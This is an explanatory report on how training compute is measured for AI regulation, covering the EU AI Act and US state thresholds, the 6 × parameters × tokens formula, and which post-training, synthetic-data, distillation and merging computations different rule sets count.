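# Measuring training compute for AI governance when data and parameters can be traded off

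## What training compute is and which laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds a set number of operations takes on extra duties, such as documenting the model, notifying an authority or publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

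The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second without stopping would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, and a thousand such chips would take about four months.

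### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

Most of the models in question are language models, which continue a piece of text by predicting what comes next. Before training, the developer cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training" and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

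Training repeats one cycle many times. The computer takes a batch of text and uses the current parameters to assign a probability to every possible next token. It then compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and calculates the average error, called the loss. The error for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1 gives an error of 0 and a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69. The computer works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and goes on to the next batch. Training tokens are all the tokens that pass through this cycle, so a text that passes through twice counts twice.

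In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. The work then comes to roughly six operations per parameter per token, a factor that follows from the arithmetic of the cycle:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its parameters into separate groups, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model might have 500 billion parameters but use 50 billion for any one token. The formula for training compute uses the 50 billion active parameters.

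Developers usually train in two stages. Pre-training is the long first run on large and varied data, which builds the model's general abilities. Post-training comes afterwards and includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen data sets and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and reported that most estimates covered only the final pre-training run. The EU and the three states discussed below also count the compute used for at least some later changes to the model. None of them counts inference, the computation used to run the finished model for its users.

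### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has a chapter on "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that show significant generality and can competently do many distinct tasks. The Act's definition contains no compute threshold. The European Commission, the EU executive that enforces this chapter, added one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The "indicative criterion" is that training compute "is greater than 10^23 FLOP" and that the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

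The criterion is only indicative, so it can misclassify models in both directions. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech. It meets the criterion but falls outside the definition because its range of tasks is narrow. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would fall inside the definition if it were unusually general. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

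A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for the businesses that build on it and, on request, for regulators. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions.

The Act itself sets the second threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model that has them is classified as a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the official text as consolidated to 27 July 2026.

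A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model exists. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep its cybersecurity adequate. These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle.

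A provider can contest the presumption, but it carries the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It has to show that the model itself falls short of the most advanced ones, and cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission strongly advises providers to submit, among other things, the number of parameters and the number of training examples. So the split between model size and data can matter when a provider contests the presumption, even though it has no bearing on whether the model crosses the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent.

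These rules, set out in Chapter V, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

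The 10^25 threshold has not changed yet. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The Commission can adjust the threshold without another such amendment, because Article 51 lets it do so by delegated act,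 a rule it adopts under powers granted by the legislature. In May 2026, the Commission's web page for its guidelines still listed only the July 2025 version.

### The American threshold

The first compute threshold in force anywhere came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but state laws still use the same threshold. Illinois does, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out, and so do California and New York.

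The three statutes are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under all three, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and both integer and floating-point operations count. This definition appears in the New York text, in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York text defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU AI Act differs slightly in that it refers only to floating-point operations.

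Duties under the American laws depend on a developer's revenue as well as its training compute. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and in New York this includes a developer that intends to use that much compute in a run already under way. Most of the duties, however, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up with little income and a very large training run would have the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU but only a few duties in New York.

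A frontier developer in New York has three main duties. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model helps with a biological weapon.

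A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of such models, and file a disclosure statement. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

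California's law is similar but gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit of large developers by an independent third party, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most notable departure from the other two laws. As of 5 December 2026, only California's law had taken effect.

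| State | Duties begin | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2027 for disclosure and whistleblower duties; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits | Davis Wright Tremaine |

### Why regulators chose one number

The Commission could not list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, and it wanted a test "simple to check" because many small companies would have to apply it to themselves. The Act's preamble gives two indications that a model is general-purpose: it has "at least a billion of parameters" and is trained on a large amount of data. Using both would have required two thresholds.

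Training compute avoids this problem. In paragraph 16 of its guidelines, the European Commission cites as an advantage that compute combines model size and data size into one figure, which is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". Compute is typically proportional to the product of the two, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each. In the same paragraph, the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves room for a different approach later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that regulators can verify the figure after training, and recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

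According to the Commission, developers typically use about 10^23 operations to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large body of data. By the formula above, a dense model of that size reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after about 1.7 trillion, and one with 100 billion after about 170 billion. The one-billion-parameter model was the reference point for setting the figure, but the figure does not specify a model size.

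### Two models with one total

Suppose that one developer trains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, and another trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Both models are invented. The totals are:

- 6 × 10^10 × 10^14 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The two models have the same legal status. Both used well over 10^23 FLOP in training, so if they generate text and have the usual range of abilities, both developers must meet the EU's basic obligations. Both models are at 60% of the systemic-risk threshold and would cross it if trained on two-thirds more tokens. Both are far below 10^26 FLOP.

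Both models took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, but the smaller had 10,000 training tokens per parameter and the larger had 100. After training, the smaller needs about a tenth of the operations to process a token, so the same chips could serve roughly ten times as much text with it. A regulator who knew only the training compute could not tell which model the developer had built or which predicts text better.

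## Which computation counts toward the total

Multiplying parameters by tokens estimates only the computation used in the training run. Developers also use computation to generate synthetic training text, run large models that teach smaller ones, score a model's answers and test ideas that fail. A model near a threshold can fall above or below it depending on which of these uses count, and published rules differ on this.

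### Four sets of rules

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines the total in two ways. For the 10^23 test, which identifies general-purpose models, the total is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For the 10^25 test, it is the cumulative compute, and the Commission asks providers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This wider definition comes from recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include.

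Suppose a small developer uses 0.8 × 10^23 operations on training and another 0.5 × 10^23 on generating private training text. Generating text does not update the parameters, so only the first figure counts toward the 10^23 threshold, and the model stays below it. The cumulative figure of 1.3 × 10^23 matters only for the 10^25 threshold and is far below it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, has an older and shorter list. Its *Issue Brief* sets out principles for measuring training compute, with a sentence or two of reasoning for most of them, but has no rule on several techniques that developers now use heavily.

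Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, drew up a third set of rules as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They exclude everything else, reasoning that another developer could reuse it to train a different model.

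A much broader approach counts all the compute a developer uses throughout development, leaving out only openly available resources that already existed. Its proponents object that the Forum's exclusions let developers keep large parts of their work out of regulatory oversight.

### Pre-training and post-training

All four approaches count pre-training. They also count the parameter updates made during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though the Forum only implies this. Post-training used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of its pre-training compute. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

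Deciding what to count is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce answers before it can learn from them, and producing them changes no parameters. Erben and colleagues count this computation anyway, since the answers depend on the model's state at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose a move by searching through possible continuations, and about 10^11 to train on that move. Leaving out self-play would omit more than 99% of the computation.

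The Commission gives no example of this kind. Its general rule for cumulative compute clearly covers the compute used to produce the answers, but it is uncertain whether producing an answer contributes "directly" to an update under the 10^23 test.

The approaches also differ on what is too small to count precisely. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let a developer skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about a particular technique. They chose 20% because the two common ways of estimating compute still differ by roughly that much after averaging. The Commission has no such cut-off, but it accepts an estimate the provider judges accurate to within 30%.

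### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced, and generating it can take a large amount of compute. In a post written with policy staff from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI estimated that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, and called this a relatively extreme case.

For the 10^25 test, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Failed experiments in generating data do not count. The line between a rejected batch and a failed experiment is not sharp, and a developer that rejects most of what it generates has an incentive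 to classify rejected batches as failed experiments.

Erben and colleagues recommend excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data. Synthetic text is easy to reuse in another training run, and an auditor can hardly tell from a data set which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. However, they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

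Much of this disagreement is therefore legal. The Commission was interpreting an Act whose preamble mentions synthetic data, while Erben and colleagues were asking which computation belongs to one particular model. Their point about auditing is strongest for text collected from the internet, which the Commission's exemption for public data addresses. It is weaker for data that a developer generated on its own chips and has records of. The Commission's rule covers private synthetic data no matter who generated it, but a developer that buys such data may not know how much compute the seller used.

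Read literally, the exemption lets a developer lower its cumulative total by publishing its synthetic data, even though the model stays the same.

Epoch AI argues that even the EU rule may be too narrow, because models now do much more than write training text. They also rate and filter data, and add reasoning steps to existing problems. For Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, models generated entire practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule would probably cover this work, since it contributed to the model's capabilities, but no example in the annex settles the question. Epoch AI's own published estimates of training compute include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation, so they are not cumulative totals in the EU sense.

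### Distillation and reward models

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that comes next in a text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) separates the computation into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce the probabilities, and training the student.

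Every approach counts the student's training. The Commission excludes the compute used to train "parent" models, and Erben and colleagues also exclude the training of a teacher whose parameters stay fixed while the student learns. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both models only when the two improve each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one model produces examples and another learns to detect them. The Forum has no rule on teachers. The whole-development approach counts a developer's own teacher in full, but not one that was already openly available.

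Erben and colleagues count the computation used to run the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities are used to train one particular student. This computation is not on the Commission's list of exclusions, so it appears to count toward the cumulative total under the general rule. According to *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), running a model forward over a text takes about 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token that training takes. For one pair in that paper, a teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion, running the teacher takes about 64 billion operations per token, while a standard training step for the student takes 48 billion.

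The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues give one for helper models in general, which is that nobody can reliably work out how much of the compute used for one model turns into ability in another. Counting the teacher's training is also difficult in practice because one teacher can train many students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations many times.

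Epoch AI considers the exclusion of the teacher's compute a serious gap, because the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Its examples include DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, and the smaller Llama 4 models, which Meta distilled from a larger one called Behemoth. The share of a teacher's compute that belongs to a student is hard to determine, but the Commission's figure of zero is surely too low when the teacher is strong.

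The EU rules may still apply to the teacher. If its training used more than 10^25 operations, its developer has separate duties for it once it is placed on the EU market. The Commission treats some internal use as placing on the market, such as use in processes essential to providing a product to others. The guidelines do not address whether using a teacher to train a student counts.

The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning and so determine what that model learns. Epoch AI objects that training a reward model can involve generating millions of answers, and points out that OpenAI researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to such models.

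The exclusion covers training a reward model but does not address running one. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how the publisher Thomson Reuters adapted an open model for legal and tax work. They estimated their compute with a method from the EU guidelines and separately listed the chips that ran the scoring model, so a reader can include or exclude them.

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce scores only if the scores can't be reused to train other models. Their example is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An outside model's ratings of the answers could help train any model, so they would exclude the compute behind them. The probabilities that the developer's own earlier version assigned to each answer are useful only for this model, so they would include that compute. For Tülu 405B,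 an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, computing those probabilities and training on the answer pairs took about 5 × 10^20 operations. The original pre-training took about 4 × 10^25, or 80,000 times as much.

### Merged weights

A developer can combine the parameters of several trained models into one. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original weights toward the cumulative total, and does the same when a developer starts training from existing weights instead of random ones.

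If a developer averages snapshots from a single training run, Erben and colleagues would count each operation once. If the merged models share a common base, they would count the base once and add the separate training of each model. For a new model built out of existing ones, such as a mixture-of-experts model assembled from ten complete models, they would count only the largest. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would then give a total of 10^25, whereas the Commission's wording points to 10^26.

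Their reason is that merging usually improves a model far less than the same amount of fresh training would, so a full sum would overstate the merged model's capabilities and discourage a useful technique. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest that regulators return to a full sum if this happens. The Frontier Model Forum counts all the compute if the developer trains the combined model further. Models that only work side by side, such as a chat model and a safety filter, have separate totals.

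### Failed branches and recomputation

Before a final run, developers test ideas in smaller runs and abandon most of them. The Forum does not count the abandoned runs because the final model does not explicitly include any information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to published research, which also improves later models without counting toward their totals. The Commission excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". If the final model continues from the weights of an earlier run, this reasoning no longer applies, and that run's compute counts under the Commission's rule on existing weights.

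Most research and development compute spending goes to the excluded work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. These are shares of money, and experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs may account for a larger share of operations. The remaining spending also includes synthetic data, some of which the Commission would count.

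Spending on all research compute was between about four and ten times the spending on final runs, which supports the claim that a narrow count misses most of the effort. A rule that counted all research compute could push many more models past 10^25 without any change in the models, so regulators who adopted it would also have to reset the threshold. It would also be hard to assign each experiment to a model, since a company may use the results in every model it trains afterwards.

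During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed again to calculate how to change each parameter. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. *Edit, Don't Imitate* reports that this recomputation increases the computation required by one third, from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token.

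The Commission and the Forum both exclude recomputation, and the Forum explains that the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable. Proponents of the whole-development approach see this exclusion as another loophole. The Forum has the better argument if the total is meant to indicate capability, since counting recomputation would give two identical models totals a third apart just because one developer had less memory. Erben and colleagues have no rule on recomputation.

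| Computation | European Commission, 10^23 test | European Commission, 10^25 test | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Whole-development approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes, including discarded samples | No rule | No | Yes |
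| Generating public synthetic data | No | No | No rule | No | No, if it already existed |
| Training a teacher | No | No | No rule | No, unless teacher and student improve each other | Yes, unless already openly available |
| Running a teacher to produce probabilities | Unclear | Yes, under the general rule | No rule | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model | No | No | No rule | No, if it stays fixed | Yes |
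| Merged weights | Unclear | All the models | All the models, if joint training follows | Shared base once, plus separate training; largest model only in some cases | Yes, unless already openly available |
| Failed branches | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recomputation | No | No | No | No rule | Yes |

The Commission lists exclusions only for the cumulative total. The table also applies them to the 10^23 test because that test uses a narrower total.

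### One model under all four approaches

A hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 0.5 × 10^24 for post-training, and 2.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, which it keeps private. The data comes from a teacher model that the developer trained earlier with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Rules | Operations counted (× 10^24) | Total | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
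| European Commission, 10^25 test | 8 + 0.5 + 2.5 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| Frontier Model Forum | 8 + 0.5, with no rule on the rest | 8.5 × 10^24 | Below, unless synthetic data counts |
| Erben and colleagues | 8 + 0.5 | 8.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| Whole-development approach | 8 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 30 | 4.1 × 10^25 | Above |

Only the Commission's figure has legal consequences in the EU, so this developer would have to notify the Commission. On the 10^23 test, its total is 8.5 × 10^24, or 85 times the threshold, and the treatment of synthetic data makes no difference to that test.

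Small changes in the facts can change the results. If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would fall to 8.5 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. If the teacher had been another company's open model, the whole-development total would fall from 4.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25. If the developer had recalculated every activation during pre-training, its chips would have performed about 1.07 × 10^25 operations in that stage alone. A developer working from chip records therefore has to subtract recomputation before comparing its figure with the threshold.

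The Commission's total is also close enough to the threshold for its 30% tolerance to matter. If a provider reports 1.1 × 10^25 and is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies take a model released by another developer and train it further. Under the Commission's indicative criterion, in Section 3.2 of the guidelines, such a company takes on the duties of a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24.

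The Commission made the criterion relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would be easier to exceed with a large model. The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to the duties on copyright and on summarising training content. The guidelines include no experimental evidence that the change becomes significant at a third rather than, say, a fifth. The Commission describes the criterion as forward-looking and accepts that few modifications may currently meet it.

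A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes and the training data it used. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third rule applies only to other companies. When the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, develops a model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. For example, if a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and the original provider adds 2 × 10^24, the cumulative total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission. If another company does the extra training, the modification is 22% of the original compute, and that company does not become a provider under the criterion. Whether the same computation creates systemic-risk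 duties can therefore depend on who performs it. The guidelines also have no rule for a chain of companies that each add less than a third.

A modifier often does not know how much compute went into the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, it must use a fallback limit, which is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other.

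The Thomson Reuters project shows how much can depend on this. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token. They had at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and the final training run for their larger model lasted three weeks. At a theoretical peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, the chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^24 operations in that time. That is about half the fallback limit if the original model has systemic risk, but about 50 times the limit if it does not.

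Estimating the original model's compute would give a limit between the two. Two of the reference models in the guidelines used 36 trillion training tokens. If Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5-397B on as many, the formula for active parameters would give about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and the limit for a modifier would be about 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson Reuters could have calculated that limit only if it knew, or could reasonably guess, how many tokens Alibaba had used.

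## Calculating compute from parameters and data

Once a developer knows which stages of development count, it has to put a number on each of them. The European Commission lets providers choose their method and describes two. One works from records of chip use. The other, which the Commission calls the architecture-based approach, works from the design of the model and the amount of data. For large dense language models it reduces to the familiar formula, with C for training compute, N for parameters and D for training tokens:

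C ≈ 6 × N × D

Anyone who knows N and D can apply the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to estimate the training compute of a range of open models, from 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for the two-billion-parameter Sarvam-1 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen3-8B.

### Where the six comes from

Each layer of a language model receives a list of numbers for every token and turns it into a new list, in which each number is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers. The weights are the model's parameters. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. A layer with 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing numbers has a million parameters, so it needs about two million operations per token. For a model with N parameters, this calculation, called the forward pass, takes about 2N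 operations per token.

The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. It starts from the error in the model's prediction and goes back through the layers in reverse order, doing two calculations in each:

- It works out how the loss depends on each parameter. The computer multiplies the number that the parameter received in the forward pass by an error signal from the layer's output, and adds the result to a total for the batch. This takes 2N operations per token.
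- It works out how the loss depends on each number that came into the layer, because the layer before needs this as its own error signal. This is another set of weighted sums with the same parameters, and takes another 2N.

For a model with N parameters, the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token and the full cycle takes 6N. The developer multiplies 6N by the number of training tokens. The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) for this formula. It reproduces Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

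The derivation leaves out some small items. The first layer has no layer before it, so it can skip the second backward calculation. Epoch AI therefore gives a backward-to-forward ratio of 1:1 for that layer and 2:1 for the others. The derivation also omits the parameter update, which happens only once per batch. Meta's batches reached 16 million tokens, so the update added a few operations per parameter to the about 96 million needed for the forward and backward passes. With very small batches, the update is no longer negligible. Erben and colleagues also ignore operations such as normalisation, which rescales numbers between layers, because matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the work.

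### Active parameters

The derivation assumes that every parameter is used for every token. When some are not, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, made this adjustment for T5-Small, an older Google model that uses half of its 60 million parameters for any one token. The paper counted three operations per parameter per token instead of six, and reached 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP for a trillion tokens.

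In mixture-of-experts models the correction is far larger. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its pre-training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The two possible calculations are:

- with active parameters, 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- with all parameters, 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

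The first figure is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the second is six times the threshold. Only the first measures work the chips did, because a parameter that isn't used to process a token adds no operations for that token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) plots forward operations per token against total parameters for well-known models. The dense models lie close to the 2N line, and the mixture-of-experts models fall far below it.

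The Commission's wording could mislead readers here. Its guidelines define the symbol in the formula as "the total number of model parameters", but they offer the formula only for dense models, where total and active parameters are the same. For other models, the general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. For DeepSeek-V3, that means using the number of active parameters.

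The same reasoning applies to sparse models, in which training holds some parameters at zero. Some Nvidia chips can skip the zeros when half the parameters in every small group are zero. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on the nonzero parameters.

### Embeddings

A language model also stores an embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up a token's row takes almost no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues exclude embeddings from N, while the Commission's total includes them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares both conventions and a third that adds attention, and finds that embeddings make up a larger share of the compute in small models than in large ones.

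Llama 3.1 405B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and its embedding table stores 16,384 numbers for each, making 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the model. In a one-billion-parameter model with 2,048 numbers per row, the table for the same vocabulary would have 262 million parameters, about a quarter of the model. If a developer trained that model on 17 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP with the table and 7.5 × 10^22 without it, on either side of the EU's lower threshold. The first figure is the correct one under the Commission's definition. It is also more accurate for the many small models that reuse the table to score every possible next token, because that step multiplies by the whole table.

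### Counting tokens

D counts repeats whether or not they improve performance, so it can be much larger than the data set. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* accounts for this by multiplying the number of examples by the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data. One of the Commission's unnamed reference models, Model G, has 2.6 billion parameters and went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion in all. The formula gives 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP. (The guidelines list 1.5 × 10^23, although the figure rounds to 1.6 × 10^23.) Counting the 61 billion tokens only once would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, wrongly putting the model far below the 10^23 threshold.

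D also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. On a sample of English, Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser averaged 3.94 characters per token, compared with 3.17 for its Llama 2 tokeniser. The Llama 3 tokeniser would therefore split the same English text into about 20% fewer tokens, and a model of a given size would need about 20% less compute to train on it.

### Long inputs

Almost all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention. Attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same input and mixes in information from those that match best. These comparisons multiply intermediate results by each other rather than by parameters, so 6N does not include them. The longer the input, the more comparisons each token needs.

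Kaplan and colleagues put the forward cost of attention at 2 × layers × input length × width per token, where width is the number of values that the model uses to represent a token. Multiplying by three for the backward pass gives:

operations per token ≈ 6N + 6 × layers × input length × width

In a standard transformer N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the second term by the first cancels the layers, and leaves attention as a fraction of the main cost:

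attention ÷ main cost ≈ input length ÷ (12 × width)

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 1/24, or about 4%, to the simple estimate from parameters and tokens. With inputs of 131,072 tokens, it adds two-thirds. To limit this extra compute, Meta used short inputs for most of pre-training, then trained on about 800 billion tokens while raising the input length in six stages to the maximum. If those 800 billion tokens were part of the 15.6 trillion and all ran at the maximum length, attention adds 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the whole run, and the total becomes 4.07 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues calculate 4.06 × 10^25 using a more detailed method, about 7% above the simple estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is ambiguous about whether the 800 billion tokens came on top of the 15.6 trillion. If they did, the corrected total would be about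 4.3 × 10^25.

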